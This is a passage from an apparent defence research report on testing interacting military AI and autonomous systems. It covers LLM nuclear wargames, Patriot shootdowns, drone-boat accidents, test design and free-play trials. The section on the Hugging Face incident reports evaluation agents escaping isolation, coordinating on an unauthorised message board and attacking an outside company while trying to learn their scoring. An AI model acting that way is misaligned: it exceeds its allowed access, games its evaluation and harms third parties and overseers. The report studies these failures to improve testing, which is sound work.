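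In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) paired newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) as the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and independently chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Payne scored the actions on an escalation ladder: 125 for nuclear signalling, 450 for using tactical nuclear weapons, 850 for threatening a strategic attack and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the scores.

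At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model ever chose any of the eight options for concession or surrender. Three moves reached all-out war, but only one was deliberate. The other two resulted from Payne's random accident rule, which had a 5–15% chance of raising a nuclear-level action by one to three rungs. Only the affected player learned that it was an accident. GPT-5.2 had chosen actions worth 950 and 725, and the rule raised both to 1,000 (all-out war), though some of the paper's footnotes still describe them as choices of all-out war. Neither accident was emergent in the sense used here, because the rule could have done the same to a single player acting alone.

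Payne compared different pairings of models in one scenario, a crisis over an alliance. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game lasted 40 turns and never rose above 125. A game between GPT-5.2 and Claude peaked at 575. Another of Payne's tables shows that GPT-5.2 never went above 250 in that scenario, so the 575 must have been Claude's move. Most of the difference between the two games therefore reflects which models were playing, and only a smaller part could reflect how they affected each other.

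A more convincing example exists, though it comes from only one game. GPT-5.2 behaved with restraint for 18 turns, and Gemini, citing that record, predicted a conventional attack on the next turn. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, which the accident rule turned into all-out war. Gemini's mistake depended on the models' shared history, so a test of single decisions would have missed it.

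Deadlines also had a large effect. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. This is one model's behaviour under different conditions, but testers need to know about it before they interpret a group trial.

The game's rules limit what we can conclude from these figures, because the side that escalated further usually gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that Payne ran all his simulations in English, so he did not test whether the models would behave differently in another language.

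*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) used a much simpler game, which allows clearer comparisons. In each round, every agent either attacks or does nothing, and the first attack ends the game. An agent does best if it attacks while the others do nothing, and worst if it does nothing while another attacks. Agents do better when nobody attacks than when everyone does. Chupilkin tested four models and ran 20 games per model in each condition. The shares of agents attacking are calculated from his counts.

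| Condition | Games ending in war, of 80 | Wars starting in round one | Agents attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown number of rounds | 52 | 51 | 49.4% |
| Three agents | 65 | 59 | 62.1% |
| Two agents that can exchange messages | 34 | 33 | 25.6% |
| Two agents that know there are ten rounds | 80 | 60 | 82.5% |

A third agent would make war more likely even if no agent changed its behaviour, because there is one more that might attack. But each agent was also more likely to attack when there were three. Of the 65 wars among three agents, 59 began in the first round, before any agent had seen another act. Those agents were responding to the written description of the game. A tester could find the same tendency by giving that description to one model many times, so the increase is not a direct measurement of emergence.

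The effect of messages has a similar explanation. Most of the reduction in war appeared in the first round, before the agents could read each other's messages. Having a channel available seems to have been enough to make them less likely to attack.

The most useful result for a test planner is that Anthropic's Sonnet model had no wars in 20 two-agent games but six in 20 three-agent games. A model can therefore appear peaceful in every two-agent test and still attack in a larger group.

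### One commander and a hundred robots

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tested swarms of real robots in mock towns in its OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme. The programme aimed to let small infantry units direct up to 250 aerial and ground robots. At the final field exercise, at Fort Campbell in Kentucky in November 2021, researchers measured the workload of a person commanding one of the swarms.

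Julie Adams and her colleagues reported the results in *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* They estimated the commander's workload from wearable sensors, using an algorithm that combined five components of effort. The estimates often crossed the threshold for overload, but the commander completed the missions, and the researchers concluded that one person could deploy a swarm of 100 robots.

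The designers intended the robots' coordination to be emergent. The commander's workload was also emergent, because it came from the combination of person and swarm, and testing either one alone could not have measured it. Mission success does not show whether the commander was still supervising the swarm during the periods of overload. The commander belonged to the team that developed the system, so an ordinary soldier with a few weeks of training might have coped less well.

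### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. Patriot's computer classifies objects on radar and can recommend an engagement or, in automatic mode, carry one out. It follows rules written by engineers and does not learn, but the incidents show how automation, crews and missing communications links can together contribute to such accidents.

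On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the battery's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because its classification criteria were too broad. The aircraft did not respond to the battery's electronic request for identification, probably because of a power failure that the aircrew did not know about. The battery's own communications equipment was still in transit, which limited what its crew knew about the surrounding airspace. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system.

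Much of this came from ordinary faults. Testers could have found the classification error with one battery and one aircraft flying a similar descent with its identification equipment switched off. But the shootdown resulted from several faults combined, since a working transponder or a better-informed crew might have prevented it. Testing the classifier alone would not have shown how readily the crew would act on its error.

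The second shootdown, which killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, is a clearer case of emergence. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the operators saw what looked like an incoming ballistic missile, but it was a false track, probably caused by interference between two Patriot radars that were unusually close together. A commander ordered the launchers to be made ready but did not order them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready. If Scharre's explanation is correct, a test with only one radar could not have produced the false track.

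In another incident in March, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16 as a threat. This led the pilot to mistake it for an enemy radar and destroy it with a missile. Nobody was hurt.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It criticised the system's largely automatic operation and poor identification of friendly aircraft, and found that air-defence systems were a long way from sharing a common picture of the airspace. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in an area with some 60 Patriot units, so there were millions of possible encounters. With that many, even a very unlikely failure could be expected to happen.

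### Drone boats in US Navy tests

In August 2025, Reuters reported two accidents in recent US Navy tests of drone boats. In one, off the California coast, a boat stalled unexpectedly. While officials tried to fix the software, another drone boat struck it, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. The boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. In the other accident, a few weeks earlier, a support vessel was towing a BlackSea drone boat when the drone suddenly accelerated. The support vessel capsized, and rescuers picked up its captain from the water. A source told Reuters that both accidents involved software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers.

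The collision may have had a much simpler cause than the failure of two loitering munitions to agree in the CNAS scenario, even though two manufacturers were involved. If the moving boat could not detect a stationary obstacle, a tester could have found the fault with a moored barge. The collision would be emergent if, for example, the second boat had relied on an outdated position report from the first. The public account does not show which happened. The towing accident looks more like a fault in one boat, although the reported mismatch between its onboard systems and the autonomy software would be an interaction between components.

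Investigators could distinguish these explanations by replaying the second boat's approach, first towards an inert object and then towards another drone boat that stalls while the two exchange data. If the boat collided only with the other drone boat, their interaction would be the likely cause.

### The Hugging Face incident

One recent incident involved non-military AI agents. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, was broken into between 11 and 13 July 2026 and disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried out the attack while taking part in an evaluation of their cyber abilities.

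METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation would score them.

This was possible because the barriers between the agents did not work, an ordinary fault that testers could have looked for with a few agents or by inspecting the barriers. The collective behaviour was emergent because a single agent cannot exchange messages with others or join them in an attack. The break-in alone would be weaker evidence of emergence, since Anthropic disclosed the same month that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

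About 500 agents did not join the attack. They may have refused, never seen the relevant messages or been busy with something else. Knowing which would help testers decide whether to concentrate on the agents' judgement or on their access to one another. If a few messages recruited most of the participants, for example, filtering the message board might have had more effect than training each agent further.

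The case matters to armed forces that plan to use several agents as independent checks, because agents that can share their reasoning are no longer independent. Testers should check that the separation works and look for communication the designers did not intend. Richard and colleagues cite the failures that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July as signs that much AI testing still lacks agreed standards and sound engineering principles.

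### Why there are no reliable rates

These experiments show that certain interactions can happen, but not how often to expect them in service, because the rates depend on rules the researchers chose. Payne's 95% figure for tactical nuclear use, for example, might have been much lower if escalation had not usually brought territorial gains. Small samples also make it hard to rule out rare events. GPT-4 took no nuclear action in the 30 runs by Rivera and colleagues, but a model that took such action in one run out of ten on average would still have about a 4% chance of taking none in 30 runs.

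Newer models may also behave differently. Payne expected his models to be superseded soon, and those Rivera and colleagues used are older still. A headquarters considering a current model should repeat the relevant experiments instead of relying on the published results.

Accidents provide more realistic evidence, but very little of it, and armed forces keep much of what they learn from them secret. The known cases are unlikely to be representative. The Patriot shootdowns led to public reports after aircrew died, and the drone-boat collision became widely known because Reuters obtained videos of it. In the Hugging Face case, the victim was an outside company that could disclose the attack itself. A near miss on a closed range, or a harmful interaction that an operator corrected in time, might never become public.

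None of these cases comes from a fielded military force of interacting AI agents. OFFSET was a research programme, Patriot used conventional automation, the drone boats were still in testing and the Hugging Face incident was civilian. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that the record does not support broad claims about how agentic systems will behave as a whole. An armed force that wants better evidence could start by recording near misses in its own exercises and the hours its systems operated near each other, both of which it needs to calculate a near-miss rate.

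## Choosing which systems to test together and searching them in simulation

An armed force can learn little from published experiments and past accidents about which of its own systems will disturb one another. Its testers have to find out for themselves, and their first step is to choose which systems to test together.

### Why nobody can test every combination

A force with 12 systems has 66 possible pairs and 220 possible groups of three. Each system is either in a group or out of it, which gives 2¹² = 4,096 possible selections. Removing the empty selection and the 12 single-system selections leaves 4,083 groups of two or more.

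Each group may also behave differently in fog or under jamming. Suppose testers want to vary five conditions (visibility, jamming, terrain, enemy strength and operator workload) at three levels each. That makes 3⁵ = 243 combinations of conditions, and testing all 4,083 groups in each combination makes 4,083 × 243 = 992,169 cases. If a computer took an hour to simulate a one-hour mission, it would need about 113 years to run every case once, and once is not enough when behaviour varies between runs. A thirteenth system would roughly double the work, because the number of groups would rise to 8,178. Including multiple copies of a system or versions of its software would add still more cases.

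*Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Lanus, Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) discusses several statistical methods for shortening such a list. A fractional factorial design runs a chosen fraction of the cases, but this makes some effects impossible to tell apart. A covering array is a list of tests that includes every combination of settings for any two or three factors. For the five conditions above, 11 tests cover every pair of settings. If each of the 12 systems is treated as either present or absent, 24 tests cover every combination of presence and absence for any three of them.

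A covering array can reduce thousands of tests to 24, but it only guarantees that a combination appears, so it reliably detects only faults that occur every time. If an interaction causes trouble in one run out of 50, a single run will probably miss it. Lanus and colleagues add that the array may not reveal which combination caused a fault. Testers must also know the relevant factors beforehand and divide continuous ones, such as distance, into a few levels.

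Machine learning makes those divisions risky. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains that designed experiments assume smooth behaviour between the tested points, but a machine learning model may respond very differently to a tiny change in its input. The usual designs therefore tend to make such systems look more predictable than they are, and can miss their worst behaviour. A covering array is still a good first pass because it needs so few tests.

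### Why testing pairs is not enough

Testing the 66 pairs would be feasible, but it can miss a cascade completely. In a hypothetical group of three, a decoy drone imitates an enemy radar, and a surveillance aircraft climbs away from any radar it does not recognise. A ground robot relies on that aircraft to relay its orders, and stops if it loses the relay.

The decoy and the aircraft pass their test because the aircraft climbs but this causes no harm. The aircraft and the robot also pass because, without a decoy, the aircraft stays in place and the relay works. The decoy and the robot have no effect on each other. When all three operate together, the decoy drives the aircraft away, and the robot loses its relay and stops on an exposed road. Testing in pairs misses this failure because it depends on both the aircraft's response to the decoy and the robot's reliance on the aircraft.

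Some effects also depend on how many systems operate together. If a radio channel carries 10 megabits a second and each drone sends 4, any two drones can share it but three cannot. Porter and colleagues therefore recommend testing together all the systems that would interact on a real mission.

### Mapping the links

Porter and colleagues' procedure starts with one mission, such as close air support, in which aircraft attack enemy forces near friendly troops. Analysts draw the systems and people involved as points in a network and connect those that can affect one another. They then label each link with how likely it is to occur, how important it is to the mission and how inflexible it is, meaning how poorly the two ends would adapt if something went wrong. A link between two rigid machines is inflexible, but a person between them usually makes it less so.

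Analysts need to decide what counts as one point. Lanus and colleagues offer a useful rule in their framework, using a network of satellites as an example. At the local scale, testers combine sensors, moving parts, AI and control software into one satellite and check that it works. At the global scale, that satellite becomes a single component of the constellation, and testers vary the number, types and positions of satellites, their connections, the weather and the enemy. Testers can trace a failure at the global scale back down through the levels to the component responsible. The framework also allows for different groups of satellites doing the same job, so testers may have to examine several groups for one mission. Lanus and colleagues propose the framework but do not test it on a real constellation.

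Mapping which systems can affect each other is probably the hardest part, because links missing from the map won't be tested. Official interface documents show which systems exchange data, but not physical effects such as one drone's rotors raising dust in front of another vehicle's sensors. Analysts should therefore also link systems that share a road, a piece of airspace or a radio band, even if their makers never meant them to interact.

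### Scoring the links

Porter and colleagues do not give a formula for combining the labels. The simplest method is to rate each from 0 to 1 and multiply them. Suppose one link joins a robotic convoy to a delivery drone that uses the same road. Another runs from a surveillance drone to an artillery unit through an officer who checks each sighting. Their scores are:

- Convoy and delivery drone: 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.216.
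- Surveillance drone and artillery: 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.048.

The convoy link scores 4.5 times as high, although it occurs half as often. But the labels begin as expert guesses, and multiplying them compounds the errors. The table shows what happens if the experts rated every convoy label a little too high and every artillery label a little too low.

| Link | Chance | Importance | Inflexibility | Score |
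|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convoy, first estimate | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.216 |
| Artillery, first estimate | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.048 |
| Convoy, corrected | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.100 |
| Artillery, corrected | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.102 |

No label has changed by more than about 30%, yet the order has reversed. A single wrong label can come close to reversing it too. The artillery link is flexible only while the officer has time to check sightings. If an attack raises the link's inflexibility from 0.2 to 0.8, the link's score rises to 0.192, close to the convoy's. When a link depends on a person, analysts should therefore score it for the busiest tempo they expect.

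Multiplying the labels also gives rare disasters low scores. A link with a 1% chance of occurring on a mission and the maximum rating on the other two labels scores 0.01, well below the artillery link. But over 100 missions, it has about a 63% chance of occurring at least once. A planner could therefore keep every link above a set level of importance, whatever its total score.

Long chains need attention as well. Porter and colleagues give an example in which a five-step connection matters more than a two-step one, because the shorter connection is unlikely and passes through a person. If each rigid machine link passes on 80% of the disturbances that reach it, a chain of five passes on 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A two-step chain with one such link and an attentive person who lets through only 10% passes on 8%.

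Test data should gradually replace the guesses. Porter and colleagues want programmes to share one network and update it as evidence arrives, but they say researchers still need to show that such networks predict which interactions matter. Until then, a sensible precaution is to have several experts score the links separately and keep any link that any of them ranks near the top.

### From coarse to detailed simulation

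Analysts next run the chosen groups through many situations in a simulation simplified enough to run fast. They then rerun the odd cases in a detailed simulation, and the most informative of those go to a live trial.

An invented example shows why the order matters. It assumes 100 computers, a coarse simulation that runs a mission in one minute and a detailed one that takes two hours. Two hours is plausible, since Porter and colleagues heard from one high-priority programme that its detailed simulations ran slower than real time.

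| Stage | Cases | Runs per case | Time on 100 computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every case in detailed simulation | 992,169 | 30 | 68 years |
| Ten chosen groups in coarse simulation | 2,430 | 100 | 41 hours |
| Fifty selected cases in detailed simulation | 50 | 30 | 30 hours |

A coarse simulation can simplify the systems' decisions, their surroundings or both. In 2020, Porter and colleagues speculated that keeping the real decision software and simplifying the surroundings might be easiest. This seems the right choice for studying interactions in most cases, since a simplified decision rule may lack the quirk that another system triggers. However, simplifying the surroundings removes physical side effects, such as dust from a drone's rotors, which would be one of the first details a modeller removed.

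Existing tools may also impose limits. The US Air Force's mission simulator, AFSIM (Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration, and Modeling), includes several techniques for modelling agents. Choate, in *Extending AFSIM with Behavioral Emergence*, found that none of them explicitly let complex behaviour arise from simple behaviours working together, so designers had to write a response for every combination of circumstances. He added a framework that combines simple behaviours. Choate studied behaviour within one agent, but the limitation matters for groups too, because a simulated drone that can only follow prewritten responses will not reproduce a real drone's unplanned reaction to a neighbour.

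Analysts have to sort through thousands of coarse runs to choose cases for the detailed simulation. Statistical debugging, a technique from software engineering, can help by comparing runs in which something strange happened with runs in which it did not, and ranking conditions by how well they separate the two. Diallo, Lynch and colleagues (2016), in *Emergent behavior identification within an agent-based model of the Ballistic Missile Defense*, applied it to a simulated missile defence system whose parts operated independently of one another.

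Simulation also makes it easy to compare how systems behave together and apart. Analysts can remove one system, repeat the case many times and see whether the behaviour disappears. Removing each member of a 12-system group in turn takes only 12 extra sets of runs. Porter and colleagues recommend a similar test inside a single machine, where testers disable modules or feed them corrupted data to find out how much the whole machine depends on each.

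Nobody has a validated model of human decision-making, so Porter and colleagues want real people to be able to take part in the detailed stage of simulation. Runs with people cannot go faster than real time and must wait until the right operators are free, so it makes sense to save them for cases in which a person's reaction could change the outcome.

A weakness of this sequence is that a problem the coarse simulation cannot show will never reach the detailed one. Testers can estimate how much the coarse stage missed only if they reserve some detailed runs for randomly chosen cases that looked ordinary. If ten such cases turn out clean, up to about a quarter of all the ordinary-looking cases could still have problems, at 95% confidence. With 60 clean cases, that upper limit falls to about 5%.

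Testers also have to repeat this work when software changes. Porter and colleagues would base the amount of retesting on the risk, including how easily a small change disrupts the system's emergent behaviour. They saw no clear way to make retesting thorough, cheap and quick.

### Searching for rare events

Even a fast simulation cannot test every combination of conditions, because conditions such as distance and timing vary continuously. If a harmful behaviour appears only when one condition lies within a particular tenth of its range, random sampling will take about ten runs on average to find it. If five conditions must each lie within a particular tenth, the average rises to 100,000 runs.

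Adaptive search uses the results so far to choose the next run. *AI-driven adaptive analysis for finding emergent behavior in military capability design* (2024), an article in the *Journal of Defense Modeling and Simulation* that appeared in print in April 2026, applies a form of it called Bayesian optimisation. The search works as follows:

1. The computer runs the simulation at a few random settings and records a result the analyst cares about, such as the share of aircraft that survive.
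2. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted result and a margin of uncertainty for every setting not yet tried.
3. A formula called an acquisition function combines the prediction and the uncertainty into a value for trying each setting.
4. The computer runs the simulation at the setting with the highest value, adds the result to the data and returns to step 2.

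One common acquisition function is expected improvement, the average amount by which a new run should beat the best result so far. If the model predicts a mean of *μ* with standard deviation *σ*, expected improvement equals *σ* × [*φ*(*z*) + *z* × *Φ*(*z*)], where *z* is (*μ* − best result) ÷ *σ*, and *φ* and *Φ* are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution.

For example, suppose the best survival rate so far is 0.70. The model predicts 0.68 for setting A, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and 0.50 for setting B, with a standard deviation of 0.20. Both predictions are one standard deviation below the best result, so each setting has about a 16% chance of beating it. But B could beat it by much more, so B's expected improvement is 0.017, compared with 0.0017 for A. The computer therefore tries B next, even though its predicted survival rate is lower. Testers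 looking for harm would use the same method to maximise a measure of harm, such as the number of near misses.

This standard approach can settle on the first peak it finds. Braafladt's 2023 Georgia Tech doctoral thesis, *Accelerated Simulation-Based Analysis of Emergent and Stochastic Behavior in Military Capability Design*, develops techniques for finding rarer results. One, PIONEER, divides the range of settings into parts and steers away from peaks it has already found. Another, VarBO, concentrates on settings where results vary more than the model predicts. The journal article demonstrates both in AFSIM.

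In the first demonstration, aircraft flew past air defences towards a target. The only setting that varied was where they turned. The researchers ran 300,000 simulations to establish the true pattern and found three narrow peaks in survival. A standard adaptive search found one of them. Over eight searches, PIONEER found 88% of the possible peaks with about 3% of the computing used for the 300,000 simulations.

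The 3% figure makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because nobody would need such a dense map to locate the peaks. The comparison with random search is more informative. PIONEER was about four times as successful as random search at finding all three peaks.

The second demonstration was a battle between two groups of four fighter aircraft. The researchers varied how close the red side came before firing its medium-range missiles, and looked for unusually large average misses, which occurred around two firing distances. Over nine searches, VarBO found 140% more of these rare results than random search with the same amount of simulation. In the search that the article illustrates, however, both methods missed one of the two areas completely. VarBO cannot concentrate its search until at least one early run has produced an extreme result.

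These results justify trying adaptive search, but each demonstration varied only one setting, and a real group would have dozens. The article calls for further work on several settings at once. It also defines emergent behaviour as rare, extreme events and treats them only as signs that an important interaction might be present. Under this report's definition, the survival peaks may not be emergent, since a planner with a map of the defences might have spotted the gaps. Two drones that weave on every flight would be emergent under this report's definition but too common to meet the article's.

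Testers who use such a search should take some precautions:

- They should choose several results to search for, because the computer looks for extremes only in what they ask it to measure. A search for low survival might never notice that friendly weapons keep locking onto friendly aircraft.
- They should record the worst single run as well as the average. Each result in the air battle was an average of ten runs, which could hide one disastrous run among nine normal ones.
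- They should not treat the share of bad runs as a rate. The search deliberately returns to bad settings, so trouble in 40 of 130 runs does not mean trouble on 31% of missions.

### Checking the simulation against reality

*Explanation exploration* (2007), a workshop paper, points out that emergent behaviour in a simulation may be valid or may come from an error in the model or its code. The hide-and-seek agents that learned to ride boxes exploited an error of this kind. A simulation can also miss a real interaction because it lacks something that causes it, and this error calls for a different check.

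A false interaction often depends on an arbitrary detail of the program. Suppose two simulated drones approach the same gap, and each moves aside if the other is in the way. If the simulation updates both at the same instant, they both move aside, see a clear gap, return, and repeat this cycle endlessly. Real drones would almost never react at the same instant, so one would go first. Adding small random delays to the simulation would end the cycle. Analysts should therefore vary such details before they report an interaction, and ideally reproduce it in a second simulation written by a different team.

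Varying such details will not reveal interactions that are missing from the simulation. The main remedy is live data. Porter and colleagues note that programmes may be able to reuse old test data to check how each system behaves alone, but are unlikely to have data on how the systems behave together. The joint free-play exercise they propose would supply some of that data.

Because behaviour varies from run to run, a few live runs can expose some errors in a simulation much more easily than others. Suppose two drones collide in 2 out of 1,000 simulated runs, then collide at least once in the first five live runs. If the simulation were right, the chance of this would be about 1%, so the simulation probably understates the danger. Now suppose they collide in 30% of simulated runs but in none of five live ones. Even if the simulation is right, this has a 17% chance of happening, so it is only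 weak evidence that the simulation overstates the danger. Testers would need ten live runs without a collision to bring that chance below 3%.

US policy divides the formal check into three parts: verification means checking whether developers built the model as they intended, validation means checking whether it matches reality closely enough, and accreditation is an official's approval of the model for a specific use. Accreditation matters here because an official may have approved a simulation for measuring one drone's range without considering whether it shows how two drones affect each other. The Department of Defense also warns that simulations accredited for traditional software need further testing before they can supply inputs to machine learning systems, because those systems may react to fine details that people and older software ignore. That extra work can be slow and expensive,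 and it may fail.

Sharing the work would reduce the cost of testing. If each of 12 programmes tested its system with the other 11, they would run 132 pair tests to cover 66 pairs, and they might also validate a dozen versions of the same simulated battlefield. This duplication is one reason Porter and colleagues favour a central organisation, which could also bring together scarce specialists with the necessary security clearances. Programmes would still run their own detailed tests. In 2020, Porter and colleagues thought the problem was probably more than five years away but would take a long time to solve, and five years have now passed.

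### What the 2025 Pentagon guidebooks advise

The Department of Defense published two guidebooks on developmental testing in 2025. The AI guidebook, from February, describes emergent behaviour as behaviour that you can't obviously predict from understanding the parts. It focuses mainly on the interaction between an AI system and its user, which may surprise the designers. A bad surprise can also undo the trust a user has built up through good experience.

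The guidebook advises preparing procedures for describing emergent behaviour when it occurs, and keeping the data throughout development. The resulting record can help developers refine the system and the plan for using it, and may later support the assurance case, the structured argument that the system is fit for use. This is sensible and takes little effort, but it begins only after the behaviour has appeared. A planner who wants to look for problems in advance has to adapt the guidebook's advice on machine learning, which is to examine average and worst-case performance separately. For the worst cases, it suggests adversarial searches, in which the result of each test determines the next. These searches need an accredited simulation, and for a group of systems the simulation must be accredited for their interactions.

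The guidebook is more specific about runtime assurance, in which a monitor checks a machine learning component while it operates and switches to a simpler, safer one when the first seems unreliable. The guidebook tells testers to verify that the monitor detects trouble in time, that the switch works in both directions and that the simpler component can do the job. They must also verify that the parts do not produce harmful emergent behaviour together. Such behaviour can also arise between systems. If a drone's safe mode is to slow down and climb, its sudden climb may be an unfamiliar event for the drone above, which then enters its own safe mode. Simulations of a group should therefore include runs that force each system into its safe mode.

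The second is the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*, from September 2025. It applies to military systems that act physically in the world, including those that work with other systems and with people. It recommends extensive simulation, a combination of live, virtual and constructive testing, and repeated tests throughout development. Its table of contents lists sections on integration between autonomous systems, how much of the range of conditions tests cover, and automated searches for outliers, but none of the headings mentions emergent behaviour.

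The overall process in the autonomy guidebook starts by breaking missions and systems into parts. This helps testers trace a requirement to a component, but an emergent fault disappears when they take a group of systems apart. A test plan that follows the guidebook should therefore state which groups the testers will put back together and why.

The guidebook is not a directive and does not assign responsibilities, so it does not settle who should test systems from several programmes together. It also excludes decision aids that do not act physically, so it appears not to cover a command-staff network such as Agent Network. The AI guidebook covers such software, but discusses generative AI only briefly and leaves a fuller treatment to later editions.

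## Designing and resourcing a free-play trial

Simulation gives testers a short list of groups and situations worth testing in a live trial. Part of that trial should be free play, because people and agents who choose their own actions will try things that no modeller included. Free play needs as much planning as a scripted trial. Planners should settle the mission first, then who may improvise, then the rules, the recording and the number of runs, because each choice limits the later ones.

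### The mission and how it ends

Suppose an infantry company is ordered to deliver eight tonnes of supplies to a bridge by 06:00. It has six robotic vehicles, surveillance drones from two makers and a planning agent. The order lets the company choose its route, timing and use of the drones. If the order also specified the eastern road, a 03:00 start and one drone ahead of the convoy, the trial would be scripted, even if the planners called it free play.

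Every run also needs a fixed end. This one might end at 07:00, or earlier if fewer than two vehicles can still move. A run that ended on delivery would miss what happens when the empty vehicles drive back and meet the next convoy. A fixed end also prevents a director from stopping the run while things are going well.

Planners should write down before the trial what they will count, such as vehicles leaving cleared lanes or operators switching a system off, and ask observers to note anything else that looks odd. Developers should not see the exact scoring. Porter and colleagues give this advice for competitions between suppliers, and add that developers should not collect training data at the test site. A convoy trained on the test town's streets may do well there but badly elsewhere.

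### Who plays freely

Engineers in Squad X, a DARPA programme to give infantry squads robots and sensors, spent six days training a system to detect people better as Marines walked around in front of it. On the seventh day the engineers parked the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected. All eight succeeded, according to Paul Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, and another disguised himself as a fir tree.

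The detector had learned what walking people look like. This was an ordinary recognition fault, since one Marine with a box could reproduce it, but six days of walking had not exposed it. The Marines found it in a day because they had a goal and could choose how to pursue it.

In Squad X, the people playing the enemy were free to choose their actions. In another DARPA programme, CODE (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment), the friendly side had that freedom. In trials at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, which DARPA announced in November 2018, up to six real drones and 24 virtual ones received objectives from a human mission leader, then worked out among themselves how to find and attack the targets. Simulated air defences protected the targets, some of which appeared only during the mission, and the drones had to operate without reliable communications or satellite navigation. An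 enemy of this kind can surprise the drones, but it does not adapt its plan to their behaviour.

| Who plays freely | What it is good for | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly force, against a scripted enemy | Comparing runs, since the enemy behaves the same way each time | Trouble that appears only when an enemy adapts |
| Red force, against a system with fixed behaviour | Finding ways to fool the system | How a crew would notice and respond |
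| Both forces, with scripted civilians | Seeing how each side's adaptation affects the other | The exact cause of an odd event |
| Everyone, including civilians | Finding interactions that nobody imagined | Repeatability, and often safety |

A sensible trial starts by letting the friendly force play freely against a scripted enemy, then frees the enemy force once the crews know their equipment. If both sides play freely from the first day, the planners may mistake the effects of a crew's inexperience for an interaction between machines.

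Trial designers can easily forget to include civilians. Role-players with errands to run will stop to film a drone, walk back for something they dropped or park in front of a robotic vehicle. If this is too dangerous near moving machines, the role-players can act in a simulator while the vehicles respond to their virtual figures. AI agents play freely unless the test staff intervene. If an engineer quietly corrects a planning agent's bad route, the trial is no longer testing that agent's own behaviour.

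Red forces need autonomous systems too, and testers rarely have genuine enemy ones. A human pilot can pretend that an American F-35 is a Chinese fighter, but an AI-controlled aircraft may not be able to. Porter and colleagues point out that if such an aircraft ignores the F-35, testers cannot tell whether it has malfunctioned or correctly recognised a friendly aircraft. Their remedy works only for systems with separate modules for perception and decision. Engineers change the label that passes between the two, so that the decision module receives "enemy fighter" when the sensors detect an F-35. The trial then does not test recognition, but it can still show how the aircraft and its partners respond to an enemy.

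Other things should stay fixed throughout the trial:

- The software version of every system. If a maker issues an update after run 10 of 21, the testers have two small trials instead of one.
- The starting memory of any agent that keeps one. Testers can wipe it before each run or deliberately let it build up, but they should decide which.
- The rules of engagement and the equipment available to each side.
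- The list of starting positions, from which the staff draw at random before each run.

### Crews and the time they need

Typical users should operate the systems in the trial. The manufacturer's engineers know which actions to avoid, and for major programmes US law bars the contractor's staff from operational tests except in jobs they would also do in combat. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) recommends embedding operators with developers early in a programme, which should produce better equipment. But those operators soon stop being typical users, so the trial needs different ones.

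New crews make mistakes that disappear with practice. Suppose a supervisor takes 60 seconds to check the first recommendation from a planning agent, then averages 35, 24, 21 and 20 seconds in successive practice runs. The trial should begin after the fourth or fifth practice run, when the times have levelled off. The practice runs should not count towards the total, but they are still worth examining because a unit that receives new equipment in wartime may have no time to practise.

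The red force needs even more preparation. A real enemy may study a drone for months, recover wreckage and share what it learns with other units. Red players who first see the drone on the morning of the trial will find only its most obvious weaknesses. In Squad X, the Marines worked with the detector for six days before they tried to beat it, which probably helped. Schmidt and Guertin (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, accept that no test can fully anticipate a clever opponent, and want systems that engineers can change quickly when new behaviour appears in the field. That is sensible, but engineers would have more to fix after fielding if an unprepared red force missed weaknesses during the trial.

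### Umpires and Millennium Challenge 2002

Umpires decide who has been hit, what a simulated explosion destroys and when a player has broken the rules. They need written rules because their decisions affect the result as much as the players' decisions do. The usual cautionary example is Millennium Challenge 2002, a US war game that combined live forces with simulation, cost about $250 million and involved some 13,500 people. The commander in charge had told reporters beforehand that the enemy could win.

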